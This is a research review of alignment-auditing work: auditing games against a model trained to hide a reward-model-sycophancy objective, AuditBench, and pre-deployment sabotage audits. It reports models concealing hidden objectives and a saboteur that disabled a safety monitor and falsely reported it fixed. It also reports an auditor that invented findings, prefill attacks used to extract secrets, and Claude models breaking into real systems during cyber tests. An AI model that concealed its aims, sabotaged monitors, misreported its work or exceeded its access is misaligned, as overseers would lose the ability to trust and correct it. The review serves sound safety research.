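Teams 1 and 2 began as a single team. On the first morning, Jack Lindsey, working from New York, found the documents in 90 minutes, before most of his teammates in California were awake. The organizers then split the team, putting Lindsey and anyone who had seen his solution on Team 1. Team 1's time is therefore the fastest result from a larger group, not a typical result for people with SAEs. Team 2 had the same tools and needed 31 researcher-hours. Fabien Roger, who tested a prototype of the game with the same access, failed to find the objective in nine hours.

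Team 3 reached the documents partly by luck. Its members noticed two made-up names in the reinforcement learning data and searched for them, which worked because the language model that wrote the documents tended to reuse names. Their questioning had already turned up mentions of reward models and an Oxford study, and they were about to search for those terms, which would have worked just as well.

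All five coauthors from MATS were on Team 4: Florien Dietz, Satvik Golechha, Austin Meek, Kei Nishimura-Gasparian and Jeanne Salle. The contributions appendix lists them only as participants in the game, with no part in building the model or in the later study of techniques. Their team's role was to check that interrogating the model would not be enough to solve the task. They identified fewer than 15 percent of the behaviors, though they noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. Without the training data, they could not rule out that someone had trained each odd behavior into the model directly. The other teams could often rule this out by looking at the training examples.

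Team 4's failure does not show that the training data was necessary. Team 3 had learned of the Oxford study just by questioning the model, which would describe the study in detail to anyone who asked about it.

### How the techniques compared

After the game, Marks and Treutlein led a study of eight auditing techniques. This time the researchers knew the model's hidden objective, so they could show that a query worked, but not that an auditor who didn't know the objective would have thought to try it.

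Searching the training data worked for someone who knew roughly what to look for. Keyword searches for general terms such as "AI model" found the documents, but most searches for combinations of words describing a particular error failed. Semantic search, which ranks texts by how close their meaning is to a query, did better. It often found the documents when given a description of an odd behavior, but usually failed when given an example of it.

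Questioning worked best when it got around the model's usual role as an assistant. One prefill attack led the model to mention RLHF or reward models in 11 percent of replies, although its secrecy training had included similar attacks. When the model wrote both sides of a conversation, the simulated user revealed something about the errors in 1.2 percent of transcripts, compared with 0.2 percent for the assistant. Having the model continue ordinary prose about an assistant raised the rate to 11.4 percent. These figures probably overstate how well the techniques work, because the model had trained on the documents in a separate stage late in its training. Even with no prompt, it produced text about the errors in 2.4 percent of samples.

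To find the relevant features, the researchers could use SAEs to see which features were most active on a suspicious input, or which ones changed the model's behavior when strengthened or weakened. They also examined the marker that opens the assistant's turn, on the theory that a model stores information about its own character there. Of the SAE's million features, 83 were active on this marker in more than 90 percent of conversations, and two of those concerned reward-model errors. The researchers had formed the theory only after noticing one of these features, so the result supports it less strongly than a successful prediction would have.

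Adding random noise to the activations did little to disrupt the model's secrecy. The model revealed its secret in less than 1 percent of answers at every noise level.

### Whether the SAEs helped

Marks and colleagues at first took Team 1's success as a sign that SAEs could uncover knowledge the model was withholding. Then they ran a semantic search with the sentence Lindsey had used. The search relied on a small, separate language model with no access to the one under audit, and a synthetic document ranked 20th in the results. Lindsey had looked through almost 200 features before finding the right one.

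A search that doesn't use the model can't reveal what the model has learned. The SAE feature may have been active simply because the sentence and the documents both discuss AI systems behaving badly, in which case the SAE was doing much the same thing as the search. And if a method that takes much less effort could solve the task, the game was no longer a good example of interpretability's practical value.

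But SAEs also worked on inputs where semantic search failed. A search starting from a recipe containing chocolate finds other recipes. SAE features for reward-model errors were active while the model wrote such a recipe, even though the text never mentions AI. One of these features ranked 18th of a million when the model wrote that wedding rings are often made of gold and needlessly added gold's atomic number, and 51st when it followed a one-line love poem with a verse about writing it. This is better evidence that the SAE was detecting something the model had learned, since these inputs don't obviously resemble the documents.

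Changing the strength of these features had large effects on whether the model exploited an error. For some errors, though, strengthening the feature unexpectedly made the model less likely to exploit them, and the team could not explain why.

They concluded that interpretability "can, in principle, provide real value for alignment audits," and that only more blind experiments could show whether it does in practice. This seems right, since the blind part of the study produced one quick success with SAEs, one slow success and a failed trial run. The best evidence for SAEs comes from researchers who already knew what they were looking for.

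Neel Nanda, whose interpretability team at Google DeepMind had been losing confidence in SAEs, commented on the post announcing the work by Marks and colleagues. He called auditing games one of the best ways so far to test how useful techniques for understanding models are. His team had found that SAEs did worse than simple classifiers at detecting harmful requests, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that the team was making basic research on SAEs a lower priority. They still listed auditing among the areas where SAEs showed "signs of life." Nanda told Marks that he was now particularly excited about tasks that involve debugging or understanding a model, partly because of the auditing game.

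Marks replied that the semantic search result should lower expectations for interpretability as a whole, not just for SAEs, because it showed that other methods were better at making sense of training data than he had realized. This fits the rule he set out later that year, that interpretability should be useful only where something blocks the ordinary methods. Here the secret was explicit in the training data, so little blocked an ordinary search.

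### Limits, and the open replication

The study's most important limitation is that the documents state the model's hidden objective. A real model's aims would more likely emerge from many scattered influences, with no passage stating them. The documents made data search possible, but they may also have made the model better at describing its objective and given the SAEs clearer features to learn. When a commenter pointed out how much depended on the training data, Marks agreed that this was "plausibly quite important" for every technique in the study.

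The comparison between teams is also weak. There were only four, they differed in size and in how long they worked, and chance strongly influenced which leads they followed. The data also contained accidental clues. Synthetic documents appeared next to one another, so a team that found one found several, and 44 of the 70,000 example conversations still contained traces of how they were produced.

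Outside researchers could not examine the original model because it was a version of Claude. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a version built on Llama 3.3 70B, along with its training data, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Marks, Treutlein and Nishimura-Gasparian were among the coauthors. The team used the same documents but replaced the later training with a simpler method, which trains the model on pairs of answers to favor the one that exploits more errors. The new model also learned to exploit the held-out errors.

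The evidence that it has a general objective is weaker, though. In the test with news articles, it favored the preferences of reward models only slightly more than those of others, and the difference could be due to chance. In the Haiku model, the same gap grew by 11 percentage points over training.

Having the model write the user's side of a conversation, or continue prose about an assistant, worked on the Haiku model but revealed almost nothing on the replication. Success on the Haiku model is therefore weak evidence of how well these techniques would work on a model with more thorough secrecy training.

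In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues also tested SAEs under less favorable conditions, using a publicly available SAE that had not been trained on the documents. They still found a feature that was active both when the model exploited various errors and when it read the documents. But in the original Llama, the same feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, so an auditor might easily have passed over it. The researchers did not run an auditing game and do not know whether the feature would have helped an auditor.

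Others have begun to use the released model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) uses it as the main test of a method that gives a model an honest second persona, which researchers can switch on and off. A small independent study, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, compared 3,573 pairs of answers, one hiding the objective and the other admitting it. Some features that were stronger in the concealing answers seem to track stock phrases, such as praise for the question. One of the five features listed as statistically significant misses the study's own threshold, and the study did not test whether any of the features cause concealment.

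A later experiment on the original Haiku model bears more directly on the dispute. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave an AI auditor various tools and had it carry out the audit by itself. SAEs trained on generic text did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model errors that connects them. A new tool that translates activations into written descriptions exposed that idea, and the auditor could then find the objective without any training data. This supports the view that the activations contain the hidden objective, and suggests that SAEs are a poor way to read it unless their own training data includes the documents. However, the new tool had an advantage because the researchers built it from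 a copy of the audited model, which had already learned what the documents said.

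## Can progress in auditing be measured?

Auditing games with human players are hard to repeat. Auditors cannot play again once they learn the answer, they vary in skill, and few experts are available to recruit. The four teams that audited the reward-model sycophant therefore provided little evidence about which tools help. In July 2025, Anthropic introduced three auditing agents, AI systems that carry out audits by themselves. Researchers can start many copies of an agent from the same state, give a tool to only some of them, and compare how often each group succeeds.

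The investigator agent studies one model in depth through conversation, searches of the training data and interpretability tools. It worked out the sycophant's hidden objective in 13 percent of runs. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 percent. The evaluation agent receives a description of a behavior, such as flattery, and builds a test for it. In 88 percent of runs, the test distinguished models with the planted behavior from those without it. The red-teaming agent holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, without looking for a particular behavior. It elicited 7 of 10 planted behaviors, but a person had to pick them out of a large set of suspicious transcripts.

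Removing tools from the investigator showed that it relied on semantic search and interpretability. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later noted that it succeeded with SAEs whose training data included the synthetic documents about reward-model errors and failed with SAEs trained without them. The success rates are uncertain because Anthropic developed and tested the investigator on the same game.

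### The argument for a common measure

In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) argued that comparisons like these could organize the whole field. He pointed to other areas of machine learning, where researchers agree on what counts as progress. Architecture researchers try to improve how well a model predicts text for a given amount of computation, and efficiency researchers try to make models run faster. These measures are imperfect, but methods that score better on them are usually better.

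Alignment researchers have nothing similar. As a result, Marks wrote, newcomers don't know what to work on, and nobody can settle whether an approach such as interpretability deserves more investment. The field defers to a few prominent people, who disagree with one another. Researchers may not know whether a project succeeded until they see how others receive the paper.

Marks proposed filling this gap by measuring how often auditing agents succeed on a standard set of test models. Auditing researchers would then build tools to raise that success rate. One example is model diffing, which looks for differences between two versions of a model, such as before and after a stage of training. Researchers usually apply a new diffing technique to some models and check whether the results look plausible. Marks would instead give the technique to an agent and measure whether the agent more often discovers,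 for example, that a model trained on insecure code has become malicious in general. He suggested the same test for methods that disturb a model's activations to get information out of it, because each method had its own evaluation and nobody could compare them.

He claimed only that this was the right kind of measure. Open-ended audits had only one good test model, the reward-model sycophant. Another problem was that a researcher who knows the answer can accidentally give much of it away when writing the agent's instructions, because most of the work in an audit is thinking of the right hypothesis.

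Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, called "numbers-go-up science" an oxymoron. He argued that great science comes from new concepts, which nobody can score against the old ones, and that nobody could have listed in advance the problems that evolution or relativity would solve. In his view, if physicists after Galileo had chosen a number to improve, they would have lost most of the progress that followed. He thought a bad measure was worse than none because it misleads people. He wanted junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else does, and thought it was healthy for them to be unsure what to work on in such a confusing field.

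Marks agreed that bad measures are worse than none, but said he was defending only one measure. He argued that a good way to prove an insight is to solve a problem nobody else can, as atomic physicists did in 1945 when they produced a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. He added that anyone who considers auditing games a bad problem should explain what is wrong with them. This is a fair answer to Ngo's general argument, but its strength depends on the quality of the test models.

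Fabien Roger, Marks's colleague at Anthropic, thought that building good model organisms was the hardest and most valuable part, and that the agents mattered much less. He expected most techniques to work almost always or almost never on a given model. Researchers can notice a difference that large by trying the technique themselves, as they had with semantic search on the sycophant. He also expected success on one model organism to be only weak evidence of success on the next, whereas a language model that improves on one capability benchmark usually improves on others.

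Marks agreed about the difficulty. He estimated that the sycophant had taken 8 to 12 person-months to build, with about 30 percent of that time spent getting the training on synthetic documents to work. He estimated that he could now make a similar model in 1.5 to 3 person-months. But he thought the agents were still necessary, because people can't track progress with a game they can play only once. He also took small improvements more seriously than Roger did.

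Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found the proposal reasonable. His largest concern was that the test models would not resemble the misalignment that worries him most. Questioning works well on current models because they are bad at keeping secrets, but he did not expect it to work on the most dangerous systems. He added that a tool might help an AI auditor only by making up for a weakness that human auditors don't have. Another commenter on *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* would hesitate to trust even an audit that found every planted flaw, since a capable system could exploit whatever the audit doesn't measure.

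Marks similarly wrote that it would be "pretty scary" if all the evidence of progress came from model organisms, because researchers might develop techniques that work only on them. He suggested also testing agents on released models whose faults were discovered later, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7, which cheated on coding tasks, and the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for flattering users. Such tests could show whether an agent finds the known faults, but nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults.

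### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) supplied 56 more test models. Marks was a coauthor, as were two people from MATS. Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviors. For example, one subtly favors Russia's geopolitical interests, and another gives Anthropic researchers only praise.

The team trained four models to have each behavior, two on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it and two on 40,000 documents that describe it. Within each pair, the team trained one model to hide the behavior by imitating answers that don't reveal it, and the other with a method called KTO, which also penalizes confessions.

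The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The team ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| Tools available in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Continuing plain text, with generated prompts | 58.0 |
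| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2 |
| Prefill attacks, with generated prompts | 51.6 |
| Any one of these three techniques, without generated prompts | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Reports from Petri | 30.9 |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3 |

"Generated prompts" means a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the technique, ran them all and gave the agent the results. Without these prompts, the same techniques gave no benefit beyond ordinary chat. Petri is an open-source auditing agent from Anthropic. Its standard scenarios mostly offer opportunities for sabotage, which few of the 14 behaviors involve. Steering toward honesty changes the model's activations by adding a direction associated with honest answers. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads.

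How a model was trained mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on models trained on documents and taught by imitation to keep their secret, but only 22.2 percent of the time on models trained on conversations and with KTO. On the KTO-trained group, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

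White-box tools raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent in the easiest group and lowered it by more than three points on the KTO models. SAEs and the logit lens provided little benefit in any group. A benchmark made only of the easiest models would therefore have overstated the benefit of interpretability. Results on the reward-model sycophant, which also learned from documents, may have the same bias.

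Some tools uncovered good evidence that the agent then failed to use. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue plain text, it never did. In runs where it read Petri's reports, it questioned the model about a third as often as usual, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test suspicions raised in the reports. For one model, which wrote code that simply returned the answers its tests expected, SAEs showed features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

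Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. It supports Marks's view that researchers should test a tool by having an auditor use it, since tests of the tool alone would have missed the problem. But it also supports Greenblatt's worry, because a more capable auditor might have used the same evidence well.

The results for individual behaviors look much as Roger predicted, and they differ in ways that an average over 14 behaviors hides. One of the easiest models to audit opposes AI regulation. The agent identified this behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with SAEs and 15 with generated prefill attacks. No white-box tool helped with the models that praise Anthropic researchers, but the agent succeeded in 14 and 15 of 16 runs when it had two of these models write the user's messages. The users they wrote said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger.

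### A check on the test models

The measure also assumes that the test models have their stated behaviors. Sheshadri and colleagues checked this with 50 scenarios per model, and every Llama model showed its behavior more strongly than ordinary Llama did. In November 2026, Kane, Jiao and colleagues reported a stricter check on 13 smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B, in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They preregistered two criteria. On prompts designed to trigger its behavior, a model had to show the behavior more than half the time. It also had to show it more often than ordinary Qwen did, with the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference entirely above 20 percentage points.

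Seven models passed, and the six that failed included those meant to favor Russia, flatter users and promote themselves. If a model rarely shows its planted behavior, an auditor who finds nothing may be right, but the benchmark counts this as a failure. A model could also fail the check because ordinary Qwen behaves the same way. In that case, the auditor has to guess which of the model's many faults the researchers planted. The main AuditBench results come from the Llama models, so this check doesn't overturn them, but it shows that a low success rate can reflect a weak test model as well as a weak tool.

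Kane and Jiao, both from MATS, needed the check to select models for a new auditing method. The method trains a small fraction of a model's parameters on examples of a suspected behavior, on the theory that a model that already shows the behavior in some situations will learn it faster. It distinguished all seven models from ordinary Qwen. However, it works only if the auditor already suspects the right kind of behavior, and the researchers did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

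Once auditing has a score, developers can train auditors to raise it. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to audit as well as the more capable Opus 4.6, but only after two failed attempts at scoring. Under those earlier schemes, the model learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established, much like what Ngo feared from bad measures.

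### Translating activations into text

SAEs did poorly on AuditBench, but there are other ways to read activations. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor then tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone. Researchers train the two together to make the reproduction as close as possible to the original, so the verbalizer has to include as much of the activation's information in the description as it can.

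Marks was the senior author of the May 2026 paper that introduced the method. The reconstructions captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations. Unlike an SAE, a verbalizer has no fixed dictionary and can write anything, including false statements. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions are more reliable about broad themes than about details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighboring tokens.

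This tool let an auditing agent find the sycophant's objective without any training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of its activations, and found one that called the behavior a known reward-model bias. The tool helped the agent find the common cause of the odd behaviors, but not significantly more of the behaviors themselves. The researchers also knew from earlier work which layer contained features for reward-model errors, which someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know. When they used a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual habits but not reward models.

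The agent sometimes did worse with more information. It often found the synthetic documents almost immediately when it could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained them. When it could also search the later training data, it mostly looked there and succeeded less often.

These results cannot be directly compared with the 13 and 42 percent from July 2025. The audited model had the same hidden objective, but the researchers had changed the auditor, its software and the grading rules. To measure progress over several years, researchers would have to keep all of these fixed or rerun the old tools with each new auditor.

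### Audits before release

Anthropic also uses auditing agents on models it plans to release. During the audit of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the red-teaming agent brought out several behaviors that the company described in the system card, the report published with the model. One was a "spiritual bliss" state, in which conversations drift toward effusive spiritual talk. Anthropic later cited its audits of Opus 4 and three other Claude models as evidence that the models were unlikely to sabotage the company's work.

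Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether a pre-deployment audit would notice sabotage. They made five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless. The saboteurs had no training in evading an audit. When given a safety monitor to repair because it kept crashing, one saboteur made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported the problem fixed.

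An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to judge the five models. He classified them all correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each harmless model. The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. In its notes on individual conversations, the agent nearly always flagged sabotage by the other two, but it lost this evidence when it summarized thousands of them. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. He still missed some, including one saboteur's plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors, which it wrote as a continuation of the words "The next time I'm deployed."

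The game was harder than a real audit in one respect, because the harmless models misbehaved more than released Claude models do. All three saboteurs' average scores would have stood out next to those of the released Sonnet 4.5. But the saboteurs were unusually easy to catch because they sabotaged work blatantly, sometimes in coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic. A model that made its work only slightly worse, or behaved well whenever it recognized a test, would be much harder to detect.

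Natural language autoencoders may help auditors detect when a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, which included a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The model declined, and its written reasoning did not mention a test, but one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." In 10 of 16 evaluations, the autoencoders' descriptions suggested such suspicion in more than 5 percent of transcripts. In 7 of those 10, the model never voiced it. The same audit traced some unexpected replies in Russian and other languages to faulty training data.

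In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models were intentionally run without their cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment had given them access to the internet. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that the company blamed its operational security, the models' "motivated reasoning" and their willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

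An audit can identify traits like these without predicting what they will lead to. It might find that a model pursues its tasks recklessly, for example, without predicting that the model will dismiss evidence that the computers it is attacking are real. In its September assessment of the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that reliably identifying the most concerning behaviors before release "remains challenging." Finding them afterward was also difficult. Anthropic had used AI agents to search 141,000 transcripts for break-ins, but Infosecurity Magazine reported that this search missed a fourth case. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others.
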